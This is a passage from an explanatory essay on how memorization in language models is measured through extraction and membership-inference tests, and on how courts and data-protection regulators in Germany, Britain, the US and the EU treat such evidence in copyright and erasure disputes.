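The 68.5% figure needs more caution than the 12.3% figure. A probability of 10^−21 over 50 tokens is typically about 38% per token, which isn't remarkable in itself. Zhang and colleagues' objection about Harry Potter also applies, because other writers had quoted and discussed *The Da Vinci Code* for two decades, while the later book had no such history when Meta trained the model. Even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* remained above it, so the result doesn't depend on borderline passages. But a threshold taken from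 one comparison book has no known false positive rate, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Is a model that memorized a work a copy of it?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the 68.5% or the 12.3% should count. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that can reproduce a work must encode that work in its weights, so the weights can be a "copy" under US copyright law. On this view, the copy exists before anyone prompts the model.

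Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will take a more practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Cooper is an author of both papers. The two positions are partly compatible, because the first paper is mainly about what the statute's definition covers and the second is mainly about what courts will probably do.

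German and British courts have reached opposite results. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, against OpenAI. It found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics and that reproducing them in outputs was also an infringement. OpenAI's appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

The same court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, a company that generates music with AI. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported on July 31 that Suno would have to pay damages. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some information but still count as copies. The court heard about academic research on recovering training data from models, and found infringement in the training,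 the model and the outputs.

The High Court in London ruled in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by Getty Images. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the judge found that the model's weights don't store the photographs and are purely the product of learned patterns. The model, works and statute were different from those in the Munich cases, so the rulings don't show that the two courts would disagree about the same evidence.

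Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reports for Press Gazette. The case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty's argument succeeds, such cases will depend less on extraction and more on evidence of how the developer trained the model.

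US courts have not yet decided whether a model that memorized a work is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper note that courts have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative of everything it trained on. In 2025, the courts in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training on books could be fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Both judges noted that the authors had presented no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

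The New York Times has such evidence in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Its 2023 complaint alleges that ChatGPT, given the start of an article, continued it with hundreds of words nearly identical to the original. In 2025 the judge allowed the claim about outputs to proceed. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing responses from Gemini.

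Membership inference plays no part in the published accounts of these cases. The court in *Bartz* relied on documents and admissions, the Munich court heard research on extraction, and the Times relies on model outputs. This is probably sensible, because a judge can read two passages side by side but would need an expert to explain why a membership score of −1.84 is suspicious and how often such a judgment would be wrong.

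### Erasure and the claim that a model is anonymous

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as that the company processed the data unlawfully or relied on consent they have withdrawn. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, so if a model is anonymous, its developer may have to delete a person's records from the training data but has no personal data to erase from the weights.

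The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out how to judge whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The chance of extracting that data from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

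The board lists membership inference among the attacks a developer might test, along with regurgitation and reconstruction of training data. It adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A null result therefore has a modest role in the opinion, alongside evidence about how the developer selected the data and trained the model.

That result can have major legal consequences. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the opinion accepts that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later use. If the model isn't anonymous, a regulator could in some cases order the developer to erase it. In 2025 guidance, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommends that developers respond to a person's request by testing the model with carefully chosen prompts to see what it has memorized about them.

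Today's attacks are too weak to support a claim of anonymity by themselves. Carlini and colleagues imagined an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty. Against a model trained on records about a million people, it would expose a thousand of them, yet its AUC would be only 0.5005, too close to chance for an auditor to notice. A random sample of 1,000 people from the training data would include none of those exposed about 37% of the time. The auditor should therefore start with the most vulnerable records, as the RULI test does.

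A positive result can be enough to refute the claim. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on records from an HIV clinic, anyone who could reliably detect that a patient's record was in the training data would learn that patient's diagnosis, even if the model never repeated a word of the record. But the auditor would have to establish the test's error rate, which is much easier with access to the hospital's training process.

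Extraction tests need adjusting for personal data, because the usual 50-token passage is far longer than a phone number. Length matters less than how hard the text is to guess. If a model gives someone's correct ten-digit number, then even if the area code was easy to guess, the other seven digits would match by chance only once in ten million attempts. A home city is much easier to guess, so the auditor should also ask the model for the home cities of people who were not in the training data and compare the success rates.

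Testing an erasure also requires the text that the developer is supposed to have erased. The person who made the request can supply it for the test, so the developer doesn't have to keep a copy. The auditor should also check for over-suppression, since it could reveal who asked for deletion.

### One dispute from both sides

Suppose a developer has published a model's weights, and a newspaper suspects that the model was trained on its website. The newspaper runs a membership inference attack on 1,000 online articles from 2019 and, for comparison, on 1,000 articles from the same year that appeared only in print. The attack flags 60 of the online articles and 10 of the print-only articles as training data, a difference far larger than sampling error would explain.

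The developer replies that other websites quoted and discussed the online articles, which could make them more predictable even to a model that never trained on them. The print articles may also cover more local subjects. A blind baseline could test for the difference in subjects but not the effect of quotation. The newspaper should therefore use the result to ask the court for access to the developer's training data and download logs, without claiming that it proves anything about a particular article.

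The newspaper then tries extraction and finds passages from 12 online articles that the model reproduces with a probability of at least 0.1%, but none from the print articles. A web search shows that five of the passages came from a news agency and appear on many sites. The other seven appear only on the newspaper's own site and are its best evidence. They show that the model contains the passages and that the developer almost certainly trained on the newspaper's text, though possibly from someone else's copy of the site. They don't show how many of the other articles the developer used.

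The developer can still argue that nobody would obtain the articles this way. If the model has a 0.1% chance of producing a passage on each attempt, someone would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting it, and every prompt already contains 50 tokens of the article. This argument may help in a US court that adopts the practical test Lemley and Cooper predict. It would probably help less in Munich, where the court treated memorization in the model as an infringement separate from the outputs.

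Suppose the developer then runs an unlearning procedure on the 1,000 online articles and repeats the attack. The attack now flags 11 of them and 10 of the print articles, and the developer's lawyers offer this as proof of deletion. The excess of flagged online articles over flagged print articles has fallen from 50 to one, or at most about ten after allowing for sampling error. The court can accept that the procedure measurably changed the model.

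But the attack had only ever picked out about 5% of the articles, so it gives little information about the rest. The newspaper should ask the developer to repeat the extraction tests, starting with the seven passages. These tests should include longer prompts and near-verbatim matches, because a procedure can easily block the exact wording. The newspaper should also ask for the loss on each deleted article, to check for over-suppression, and for a comparison with a model, even a small one, retrained without the articles.

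Removal wouldn't undo any earlier infringement. It matters mainly for the remedy, because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and a developer might offer unlearning as an alternative to destroying its model. Copies of the old weights that others have downloaded would still contain the seven passages.

If the parties settle, the newspaper should insist that the settlement specify which model versions it covers, which tests the developer must pass, and who will run them. Chris Castle, who runs a research hub on unlearning for musicians, warns that a promise to remove works from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them (Houghton, 2026, *Can AI Unlearn Music?*).
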